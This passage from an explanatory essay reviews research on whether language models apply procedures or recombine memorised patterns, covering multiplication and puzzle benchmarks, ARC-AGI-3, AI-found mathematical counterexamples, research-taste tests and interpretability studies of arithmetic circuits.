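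Problems of equal length provide better evidence. If a solver succeeds on problems whose parts appeared together in training but fails on those whose parts appeared only separately, length can't explain the difference. Wrong answers that reproduce a familiar combination also suggest that the solver relies on combinations it has seen.

### Multiplication in 2023

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) looked for such evidence in multiplication and two other tasks. ChatGPT got 55% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right, and GPT-4 got 59%. With larger numbers, accuracy fell almost to zero.

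The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplications. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did far worse on larger ones. Training on the written steps didn't fix this, and neither did training long after accuracy had levelled off. The suddenness of the drop is more informative than the drop itself, because a solver who makes occasional slips should do only slightly worse on slightly longer problems.

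To multiply 49 by 7, a person works out 7 × 9 = 63, writes 3 and carries 6, then adds the 6 to 7 × 4 to get 34, which gives 343. Dziri and colleagues split each problem into partial calculations like these and counted how often each one appeared in the training data. The calculations in problems the models solved correctly had appeared significantly more often than those in problems they got wrong. The researchers concluded that the models match parts of solutions they have seen instead of applying the rules of multiplication.

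This is only a correlation, and common calculations may also be easy ones. For example, a number with many zeros produces the same few partial results repeatedly, and a solver who follows the rules would find it easy too. The written steps are stronger evidence. On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size absent from the training data, 82.3% of the correct answers came after at least one wrong step. The model can't have reached those answers simply by following the steps it wrote.

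Dziri and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, the chance of a correct answer falls exponentially with the number of steps. One assumption is that a model rarely recovers from an error. Models that now reason at length can check and revise their work, so the proofs don't set a limit for them.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles that they could enlarge gradually. In one, River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.

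Every model, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved almost no problems beyond a certain size. In Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt hardly helped. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

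*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, raised three main objections, one of which is plainly correct. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, yet Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models wrong for failing to find one. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) made the same objection and repeated the experiment with only solvable cases. The Apple team dropped the impossible cases from a later version of their paper. But the models had mostly failed from three pairs onwards, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves.

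Another objection is that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, a solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes about 82,000, which exceeds the limit of 64,000. Lawsen accepts that most models collapsed well before this point and suggests that they cut their answers short to save tokens. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. Stopping early would leave the list of moves unfinished but would not produce a wrong move.

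Lawsen also asked models for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, and nearly all of them succeeded, though there were only a few trials. This suggests they had the procedure in some form. But Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model could have stored the program as a solution template. Writing the program also doesn't show that the model can carry out the steps.

The early errors are also inconclusive, because accumulated slips would produce them too. If the first error comes after about 40 moves on average, the error rate is about 2.5% per move, and the chance of 255 correct moves in a row is only 0.2%. But at that rate a model would solve the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, less than half the time (0.975³¹ = 46%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved it almost every time. A constant error rate therefore can't explain both the early errors and the five-disk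 results.

### A collapse without a change of method

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that a constant error rate fits poorly. They propose that small errors in a model's attention build up with the length c of the task, and that the model writes a wrong token when the total crosses a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

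accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this with a constant error rate, with r set to 0.0001 and both curves matched at length 100.

| Length | Constant error rate | Errors that build up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 96% | 100% |
| 50 | 80% | 98% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 40% | 22% |

In the last column, accuracy stays almost perfect and then drops steeply, although the solver uses the same method throughout. This drop resembles the collapse in accuracy on Apple's puzzles.

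Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using 200,000 prompts across eight tasks. For Tower of Hanoi, they labelled the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would fail, and supplied a simple rule for every move. Accuracy still collapsed, and the formula's curve fitted the results. It also fitted the results for multiplication and another task from *Faith and Fate*.

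A formula with two adjustable parameters can fit many smooth falling curves, and a version in which errors build up more slowly fitted about as well. The results therefore support the general idea that errors accumulate more than they support this particular mechanism. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors on ordinary addition followed no regular curve, perhaps because the model used different methods for different lengths. The formula did fit when the prompt made the model follow one method.

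The collapse therefore doesn't support Apple's claim of a failure of reasoning, because a solver that follows the right procedure with small errors could collapse too. The results still show that early-2025 models could not reliably carry out a long procedure, even one they had been given. Length was not the only factor, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves in Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. But River Crossing also requires a search for each move, whereas a fixed rule gives every move in Tower of Hanoi.

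### Newer models on long problems

Newer models can solve longer problems, but they still failed on long ones in the first half of 2026. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and nine adjustable puzzles, again reports that performance on Tower of Hanoi collapses sharply as the number of disks grows. On the other puzzles in *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models from before late 2024 solved almost nothing, while the best model in March 2026 solved 27% when asked directly. GPT-5.2 solved 81 times as many puzzles at its highest reasoning effort as with no reasoning, even though 35% of requests at the highest setting failed before it returned an answer. Models have improved quickly since March, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026.

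Written steps let a model store intermediate results. According to *Think Fast* (2026), the best models can reliably follow only five or six linked facts when they write no reasoning. A test that forbids written work may therefore measure this limit rather than whether the model has learned the procedure.

An assessor can find where a long solution goes wrong by asking for the state of the puzzle after every move. *LEAD* (2026) uses this format for Tower of Hanoi and a checkers puzzle, with the best strategy given in the prompt. The assessor can then tell whether a model departed from the strategy or chose the right move but recorded its result incorrectly.

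### Harder, combined and different problems

The puzzles mainly vary length. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, separated three kinds of test by controlling what a model practised beforehand.

| Kind of test | Practice problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Harder case | Count the rectangles in an octagon with its diagonals | Do the same for a 12-sided figure |
| Combination | Find the greatest common divisor of two numbers; find the roots of a polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials |
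| Different approach | Count the possible words case by case | Count too many words, then subtract the impossible ones |

A computer generated the problems from 40 question templates. For each test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on 1,000 practice problems.

Practice carried over best to harder cases, but the amount varied by task. On logic puzzles, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points at the practised levels and by 53 points one level higher. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For greatest common divisors, accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% after practice on the first four levels.

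Practice improved accuracy much less on problems that combined two skills than on problems that tested each skill separately. Accuracy on one geometry skill rose from 13% to over 80%, and the model often solved more than 69% of the problems for each separate skill. If combining two such skills required nothing beyond the skills themselves, the model should have solved about half of the combined problems (0.69² = 48%). But accuracy on most combinations rose by only a few points or not at all, and the two largest gains were 7.5 and 15 points.

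The polynomial example shows how hard it is to write a problem that tests only whether a solver can combine skills. The two polynomials are (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so their greatest common divisor is x² + 1. But the practice problem asked for real roots, and x² + 1 has none. A solver who combined the practised skills exactly as learned would find the root 1 for the first polynomial and the roots 2 and −2 for the second, and wrongly conclude that they have no common factor. A model that fails this problem may therefore still be able to combine what it knows.

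Accuracy mostly stayed near zero on test problems that needed a different approach. The one notable gain, of 10 points, came from variants that the old method could still solve. In a task about matrices, practice raised accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it by 30 points on problems that needed a new approach, which the model had often solved before practice. Practice similarly made the water-jar students worse at an easy subtraction.

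*OMEGA* also contains evidence that calculation errors don't explain every decline. In DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to matrix problems, calculation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at the easiest level to less than 40% at the hardest, and guesses about the answer replaced it. The remaining calculations were more accurate at the harder levels, so the model was failing partly because it calculated less.

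### Whether practice teaches new combinations

Controlled studies from 2026 suggest that reinforcement learning can extend combinations a model has already seen, but seldom creates new ones from separate skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used operations on stored data, such as inserting 4 into the list 1, 2, 3 to get 1, 2, 4, 3. One copy of a model practised single operations, and another practised chains, in which each operation changes the result of the previous one.

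The copy that practised single operations got better at them but barely improved on chains, while the copy that practised chains improved on chains and did about as well as the other on single operations. The contrast was greatest in a task that split into branches and merged their results, where the copy trained on single operations performed them almost perfectly but solved almost none of the larger complete problems. The comparison somewhat favours chains, because both copies had the same number of training steps and each chain contains several operations.

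He and colleagues explain the result with an upper limit on failure:

P(failure on a chain) ≤ C × ε

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how well practice covered the situations that arise in chains. If practice matched those situations exactly, C would equal the number of steps, so with a 1% error rate, at most 30% of 30-step chains would fail. If some situation were three times rarer in practice than in the chains, C would be at least 90 and the limit on failures would be at least 90%, so a low error rate on single operations would guarantee almost nothing about the chains.

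Practice on short combinations of steps can improve performance on longer ones. Krishnamurthy and colleagues had to include simple chains in their written solutions, but these chains had only two parts, and reinforcement learning then improved the model's performance on chains of three to five parts. In *Composition-RL* (2026), practice on pairs of joined problems raised accuracy on three joined problems from 40% to 69% for a model with 4 billion weights, and from 58% to 78% for one with 30 billion.

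These tests partly measure whether models can handle longer problems, since the models had already practised joining two parts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) warns that researchers sometimes confuse this ability with combining steps in new ways, and studies the two separately. The main counterexample is still the result from Yuan and colleagues, whose models learned to combine functions they had seen only individually.

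The training method also affects which wrong answers models give. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on solutions often reproduced familiar combinations when they failed on new ones. Reinforcement learning reduced this, but it helped more with longer problems than with new combinations, especially when the problems were just beyond the trained length.

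In the typing problem, an assessor could test unequal hours and partly finished jobs separately, then together. If a model solves 90% of each kind and its errors on the two are independent, it should solve about 81% of the combined problems (0.9 × 0.9). A score near 81% would suggest that it can combine the two changes, as most of Reed and Bolstad's students could once they had mastered each one. A score of 30%, with most wrong answers allowing for the extra hour but not for the typing already done, would be strong evidence that it can't combine them.

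## Testing with invented rules and open research questions

A problem that combines two familiar changes may still have a solution in a model's training data. An assessor can avoid this by inventing the rules of a problem, so that the solver has to apply or discover them for the first time, or by asking a question nobody has answered.

### Adding in base 9

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, changed one basic assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks. For example, Python lists counted from 1 instead of 0, and chess knights and bishops swapped starting squares. GPT-4 could always name the new squares, but its accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 88% to 54%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

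Another task was to add two-digit numbers in bases other than 10. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and a column carries at 9. To add 27 and 35, a solver adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine with three left over. The solver writes 3, carries 1, and adds 1 + 2 + 3 to get 6, so the answer is 63. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit gets 62.

As with base 8, some sums in base 9 come out the same as in base 10. About a quarter of random two-digit sums in base 9 need no carrying, so a solver who ignored the base would get those right. An early version of Claude scored 99.8% in base 10 and 0.2% in base 9, which suggests that Wu and colleagues left out sums that need no carrying.

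They also checked whether the models understood each base by asking which number comes next. In base 9, for instance, 30 follows 28. The table shows GPT-4's results on this check and on two-digit addition with written steps.

| Base | Next number | Addition, no examples | Addition, 1 worked example | Addition, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 60% | 97% | 100% |
| 9 | 90% | 39% | 48% | 88% |
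| 10 | 100% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| 11 | 91% | 57% | 26% | 87% |
| 16 | 100% | 74% | 49% | 89% |

GPT-4 could usually count in base 9 but got most of the sums wrong. Without examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. How often a base appeared in the training data therefore seems to have mattered more than how close it was to base 10.

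With the examples, GPT-4 recovered most of the loss, so it could carry out much of the procedure once it had seen the steps. Gemma-2 9B largely failed to learn base-8 addition from examples, but those examples gave only the answers.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that adding in base 9 may be slightly harder than in base 10, because the sums have more digits on average. They expect that people could do the changed tasks with enough time, but they didn't test anyone. Many web pages also explain base 9, so a later model that adds correctly in it may simply have had more practice.

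### Grids and games with unknown rules

In the ARC-AGI tests, which the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019, the solver has to work out rules that the designers invented. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, which are examples with answers but no steps. Suppose the first grid of every pair contains blue shapes, and in the second grid the shapes with a hole have turned red. The solver then gets a new grid of blue shapes and has to produce the matching second grid exactly.

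ARC-AGI-2 kept this format but made the rules harder, for instance by having several rules interact. ARC-AGI-3 (Chollet, 2026) replaced the grids with turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it.

ARC Prize, which runs the tests, tried the games on about 500 members of the public. People could solve every game, while the best models scored below 1% in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18% later that spring, and describes ARC-AGI-2 as almost saturated by then.

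The gap closed within months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 99.9% for that model on games whose contents are not public. In November, its successor GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and came close to full marks on the older tests, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *OpenAI翻车！GPT-6.2 Astra被批“史上最差”，内部员工连夜弃用* (2026).

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize originally used the second-best person's result as the baseline, but changed it because luck had too much influence, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains. The baseline is now the median number of actions among people who completed the level. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than this on 96% of levels. People who gave up don't count towards the median, so a typical person would do worse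 than the baseline.

The model's notes and programs are better evidence of how it played. In one game with coloured mechanisms, it invented a shorthand for its plans, such as "extend8 to3". In a maze game, where ARC Prize also let it write and run code, it first wrote a program for finding its way. It then added one for fighting guards and another for guards that move, and it checked its predictions against what happened. Each new element in the game made the earlier program insufficient, just as Florence's extra hour makes the typing solution insufficient, and the model extended its method instead of repeating it.

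### Two disputes about the scores

GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% came from a set-up that preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed long histories. In ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the same for every developer's models, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. There it scored 62.7%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats the difference as a reason to doubt the higher figure. (A harness is the software that connects a model to a test.)

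That headline overstates the result. According to ARC Prize, the more generous harness gave the model memory but no information about the games. People also remember what they were thinking a move ago, so the 99.9% is the better measure of whether the model can learn unfamiliar rules. The 62.7% also depends on how well the model writes notes to itself, but it is the fairer figure for comparing models from different companies.

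The other dispute is about training on similar puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with far more computation. OpenAI had trained the model on about three-quarters of the public practice puzzles. Critics called this an unfair advantage, while defenders replied that the practice set exists for training and that the test puzzles were different.

Such practice can matter a lot, as it did when Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of a reasoning test. ARC Prize does not report whether OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If OpenAI did, the model could have learned a good general way to explore these games, but it would still have had to discover the rules of each new one.

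The score is therefore strong evidence that the model can learn new rules within this kind of game, but weaker evidence about situations where the rules change at random or nobody has set a goal. ARC Prize makes a similar point when explaining why it doesn't regard the result as proof of artificial general intelligence.

### Erdős's question about distances

An open research question goes further than invented rules, because not even the assessor knows the answer. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly 1 apart. A row of points spaced 1 apart gives n − 1 such pairs, and a large square grid gives almost 2n. Some arrangements give more pairs, but Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n. He proposed n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows.

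In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. The model constructed arrangements of n points, for larger and larger n, with n^(1 + δ) pairs for a fixed δ greater than zero. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014 (*An OpenAI Model Has Disproved a Central Conjecture in Discrete Geometry*, 2026). With exactly n^1.014 pairs, having 10¹⁰⁰ times as many points would give each point only about 25 times as many partners on average. But the conjecture requires the extra exponent to shrink to zero as n grows, so any fixed δ greater than zero disproves it.

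Outside mathematicians, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, verified the proof. Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026) quotes Gowers calling it a milestone in AI mathematics. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result an AI had produced autonomously that was "exciting in itself".

The construction uses class field towers, an existing tool from number theory, so the model did not invent all its mathematics, which human mathematicians seldom do either. Part of the difficulty was recognising that this tool could answer a question about points on a plane. Most of Gick and Holyoak's participants needed a hint to make a distant connection. No one could have given the model such a hint, because no one knew which tool would work.

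### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that turn one list of numbers into another using polynomials, which are expressions built by adding and multiplying. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, the map sends nearby points to different points. According to the conjecture, a polynomial map whose determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere can always be reversed by another polynomial map.

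In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample found with the company's model Claude Fable 5. In one form, it turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

u = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

v = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

w = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, so the map doubles every tiny volume and flips it like a mirror. At the point (0, 2, −16), x is 0, so u = −16 + 4 × 4 = 0, v = 2 and w = 0. At the point (1, −1, 5), 1 + xy is 0, so u = 0, v = −1 + 3 = 2 and w = 2 + 3 − 5 = 0. Both points end up at (0, 2, 0), so you can't tell from the result which point it came from, and the map has no inverse.

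Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* includes a short program that checks the counterexample. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified the counterexample with the proof-checking program Isabelle on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*).

In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao considers the counterexample very quick to verify but highly unlikely to have been found by brute force. A rough count supports the second point. Three polynomials of these degrees together have up to 239 coefficients. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹¹⁴ combinations to try, and this example needs larger coefficients.

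It is harder to tell how far the result recombines known techniques. The finished formula uses only school algebra, but it doesn't show how its discoverer found it. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credits the mathematician Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map. Judging the model's own share would require the full record of what people asked and what the model tried.

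### What a proof shows about the model

The models can't have retrieved the solution in either case, because it didn't exist when developers trained them. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that Claude, asked about the Jacobian conjecture a couple of days after the announcement, replied that it was still open and that no counterexample was known. Anyone relying on a model's stored knowledge would have got the same answer.

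A published solution to either of these two problems would be well known. For a less famous problem, the assessor should first search for an overlooked solution, because "open" sometimes means only that the person who listed the problem didn't know the answer.

A long proof in which every step holds is also very unlikely to be a lucky guess, unlike a correct answer on a multiple-choice test. These results show that the models, at least with the help they had, can produce solutions they could not have copied from a stored one. The general claim that language models can only repeat their training data is therefore no longer tenable.

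But a proof in geometry doesn't show how well the same model would handle the riddle about the cowboy or a problem in biology. It is also little evidence of what weaker models can do. OpenAI's model was not available to the public, so someone choosing a cheaper model to mark homework can't rely on the result. A later model's proof also doesn't change the fault that Huang and colleagues found in o1-mini.

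### Asking about the failures

A single success also doesn't show how often a model succeeds. Suppose a developer tries a model on 500 open problems, and it has a 1% chance of solving each one. The chance that it solves at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%. The developer could then announce a real and important proof even though the model fails 99% of the time.

The failures matter for predicting what will happen on the next problem, but they don't make the proof less valid or make it more likely that the model retrieved it. To make that prediction, an assessor should ask how many problems the developer tried, how many attempts the model made at each, and who chose which results to publish. The choice of problems also matters. In August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* noted that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from Erdős's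 problems, and that mathematicians were trying to work out what made those problems different.

TheoPhysEval, a test in theoretical physics, avoids much of this uncertainty by fixing the problems in advance, so that every problem counts towards the success rate. The physicist Suvrat Raju and a colleague collected 50 small, unpublished research results. Each would take a leading researcher about a day, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). With access to the web and other tools, GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 (98%), and each right answer needed only one prompt from a person.

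The researchers first scored the model at nearly 90%. To find out where it had gone wrong, they showed it the human solutions, and it pointed out subtle errors in them. The researchers checked again and found that several of the answers they had marked wrong were right. This was possible because both the researchers and the model could check the calculations.

TheoPhysEval rules out retrieval, but an unpublished calculation can still be of a familiar type, as the new problems in GSM1k were. Compared with the two mathematical results, TheoPhysEval is therefore weaker evidence that a model can find a new approach, though it is better evidence of reliability.

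### When nobody can check the answer

Much research can't be checked quickly. Someone who chooses between two research plans may not learn for years which was better, and may never learn what the rejected plan would have produced. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can make such choices about AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They treated that researcher's preference as the "right" answer, and other researchers' scores agreed with it 77% of the time.

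Claude Fable 5, the model behind the Jacobian counterexample, did best of the models tested, choosing the preferred proposal 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Most of the others were close to chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the leaders on general tests of carrying out tasks independently. With only 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so small differences between models mean little. But Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol showed no sign that their skill at other tasks carried over to judging proposals.

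Part of the failure seems to come from judging proposals by the wrong standard. Some pairs of proposals answered the same question and others answered different ones. Fable 5 got 69% of the 74 mixed pairs right, so it must have got only about 4 of the other 18 right, compared with about 9 expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although the instructions told them not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by an average of 17 percentage points.

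Seeing examples of researchers' earlier preferences didn't reliably help either, as some models improved and others did not. In their explanations, the models often relied on simple rules, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is similar to a student learning from the typing solution to write h after every fraction.

The scores measure agreement with researchers, not whether the chosen research would succeed. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and objected that Fable 5 wrote little reasoning and couldn't search the web. If a model's answer had reflected something the researchers missed, the test would have counted it as wrong. In TheoPhysEval, the model's work could reveal the physicists' mistakes, but no equivalent calculation can settle which of two proposals is better.

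Models do much better at research decisions when experiments have a measurable result. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and human experts eight research problems and had them decide which experiments to run, while a separate AI system wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert's results using less than half the computing time, though with only eight tasks the true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

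Sherburn's test fixed the problem and the measure of success in advance. frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which measures are worth improving. *TASTE* comes closer to testing that judgment. With a way to check answers, developers can also reward correct ones in training, and a user can generate a hundred attempts and keep the one that passes. Without a check, generating a hundred proposals doesn't make a good one easier to find.

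An assessor can still test part of a skill whose answers can't be checked by making a change that shouldn't matter. Baig and colleagues showed models each pair of proposals in both orders, and some models' stated preferences shifted by up to 25 percentage points. Only the order changed, so the assessor can tell that something other than quality affected the choice, even without knowing which proposal was better. A model that gives the same answer in both orders may still be applying a bad rule consistently.

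## Looking inside the model for its procedure

When two typists start together, the multiply-and-divide shortcut and the rate equation give the same answer for any pair of hours, so an assessor who sees only answers has to change a condition of the problem to tell them apart. Someone who can inspect the computation can look at the intermediate values instead. If Ann takes 10 hours and Florence takes 5, a solver that adds rates has to represent their combined rate, 3/10 of a manuscript per hour, while one that uses the shortcut needs the product of their hours, 50, and the sum, 15.

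Suppose researchers found a representation of the combined rate, 3/10, inside a model and changed it to 4/10. If the answer moved from 3 hours 20 minutes to 2 hours 30 minutes, that would be strong evidence that the model was using the combined rate. They could then look for the same representation in the problem with Florence's extra hour. Florence types a fifth of the manuscript in that hour, and the pair type the other 4/5 at the combined rate, which takes 2 hours 40 minutes. If changing the rate also changed this answer as predicted, the model would be applying one procedure to both problems rather than using two templates.

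### Finding components and altering them

Researchers have mostly looked for a model's procedure on shorter problems, such as sums. They begin by looking for components whose activity varies with something a procedure would need, such as the last digit of the answer. Finding such a component is only weak evidence that the model follows the procedure, because a model can hold information it doesn't use. In some of the analogies that Lee and colleagues studied, the model's hidden states contained the right facts but its answer was wrong.

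The researchers therefore alter the component and see whether the answer changes as they predicted, as in the work on function vectors and on the rule behind 3 + 3 = 7. They can switch it off or replace its activity with its activity on another prompt, which is called patching. For example, they can run the model on "226 − 68 =" but give a component the activity it had on "21 + 17 =". If the model then gives 38 a higher probability and 158 a lower one, the component matters for the calculation. A predicted change is better evidence than an error alone, because breaking enough of any model will produce errors.

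### A small network that changed its method

In the classic demonstration, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, where the count starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of those right, but it did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

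The trained network turns each number into an angle. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency. Counting up by 113 then makes k full turns and returns to the start, so adding angles has the same effect as adding modulo 113. The network combines the angles with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

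sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer c with a third:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For 100 + 50 and c = 37, a + b − c is 113, a whole number of turns, so the cosine is 1, the maximum. But with k = 1, the wrong answer 38 would score 0.998. The network separates neighbouring answers by adding each answer's scores at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, 37 would score 5 and 38 would score about −2.

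When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these five frequencies from the output, the predictions became much worse. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all but the five reduced the loss by 70%.

Knowing the five frequencies also let the researchers follow both methods through training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using these frequencies. It then gradually built the trigonometric method until about pass 9,400, while its results on unseen pairs stayed poor. Its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only after that, as it lost the memorised answers. The training included a penalty on large weights, which favoured the trigonometric method because that method needs smaller weights. Without this or a similar constraint, the networks' accuracy on unseen pairs never jumped.

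The score on the training pairs was the same before and after the change of method, and even the score on unseen pairs rose only well after the general method had formed. But the method is not fully general. Its angles are fractions of 113, so the network would need retraining to add modulo 114.

Later work found the same trigonometric method in a different kind of network, an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures (*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, 2026). However, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can lead networks to different circuits for the same task, so networks with equal scores may use different methods.

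### Many narrow rules

Nanda and colleagues' network learned only modular addition. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four ordinary language models, chiefly Llama3-8B, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which left no room for written steps. The numbers went up to 1,000, and the model reads each one as a single token.

Patching identified a set of components that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on such prompts. In the feed-forward networks of the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough for each operation. Most of these neurons follow a narrow rule. One is active for subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180 and makes every answer in that range more likely. Others respond to patterns such as an even first number. Each rule raises the probability of 158 a little, and together they make it the model's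 answer. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to rules of these kinds.

The researchers then switched off all the neurons for one kind of rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on calculations to which the rule applied, and by less on other calculations. The model could still solve many calculations to which the rule applied because several rules support each answer. When the model made errors, plenty of rules applied, but together they gave the right answer slightly less support.

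Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. They acknowledge that people defined the categories of rules, and that models that process numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a more orderly procedure. They found that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, a curve that rises as it turns, and they propose that the models add by rotating it, much as Nanda and colleagues' network does. Nikankin and colleagues' account may partly overlap with this one, since a neuron that responds to every tenth number also follows a cycle. They accept that models use such cycles but consider them only part of the mechanism.

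### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. Their method, described in the companion paper *Circuit Tracing*, replaces part of the model with a more interpretable copy. The copy contains 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept. They traced which features influenced an answer, then tested the result by altering those features in the original model.

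For 36 + 59, they found two parallel paths. One estimates the answer at roughly 92. The other uses only the last digits. In this path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for sums ending in 5. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

The last-digit feature was also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped the model predict that a period of about 39 minutes starting at minute 6 would end at minute 45. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998 instead.

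The same component contributed to a sum and to a citation, and altering it changed the citation as predicted. A score can't supply this kind of evidence. But the experiment doesn't show how the model recognised that the citation called for addition, which Lindsey and colleagues leave as an open problem.

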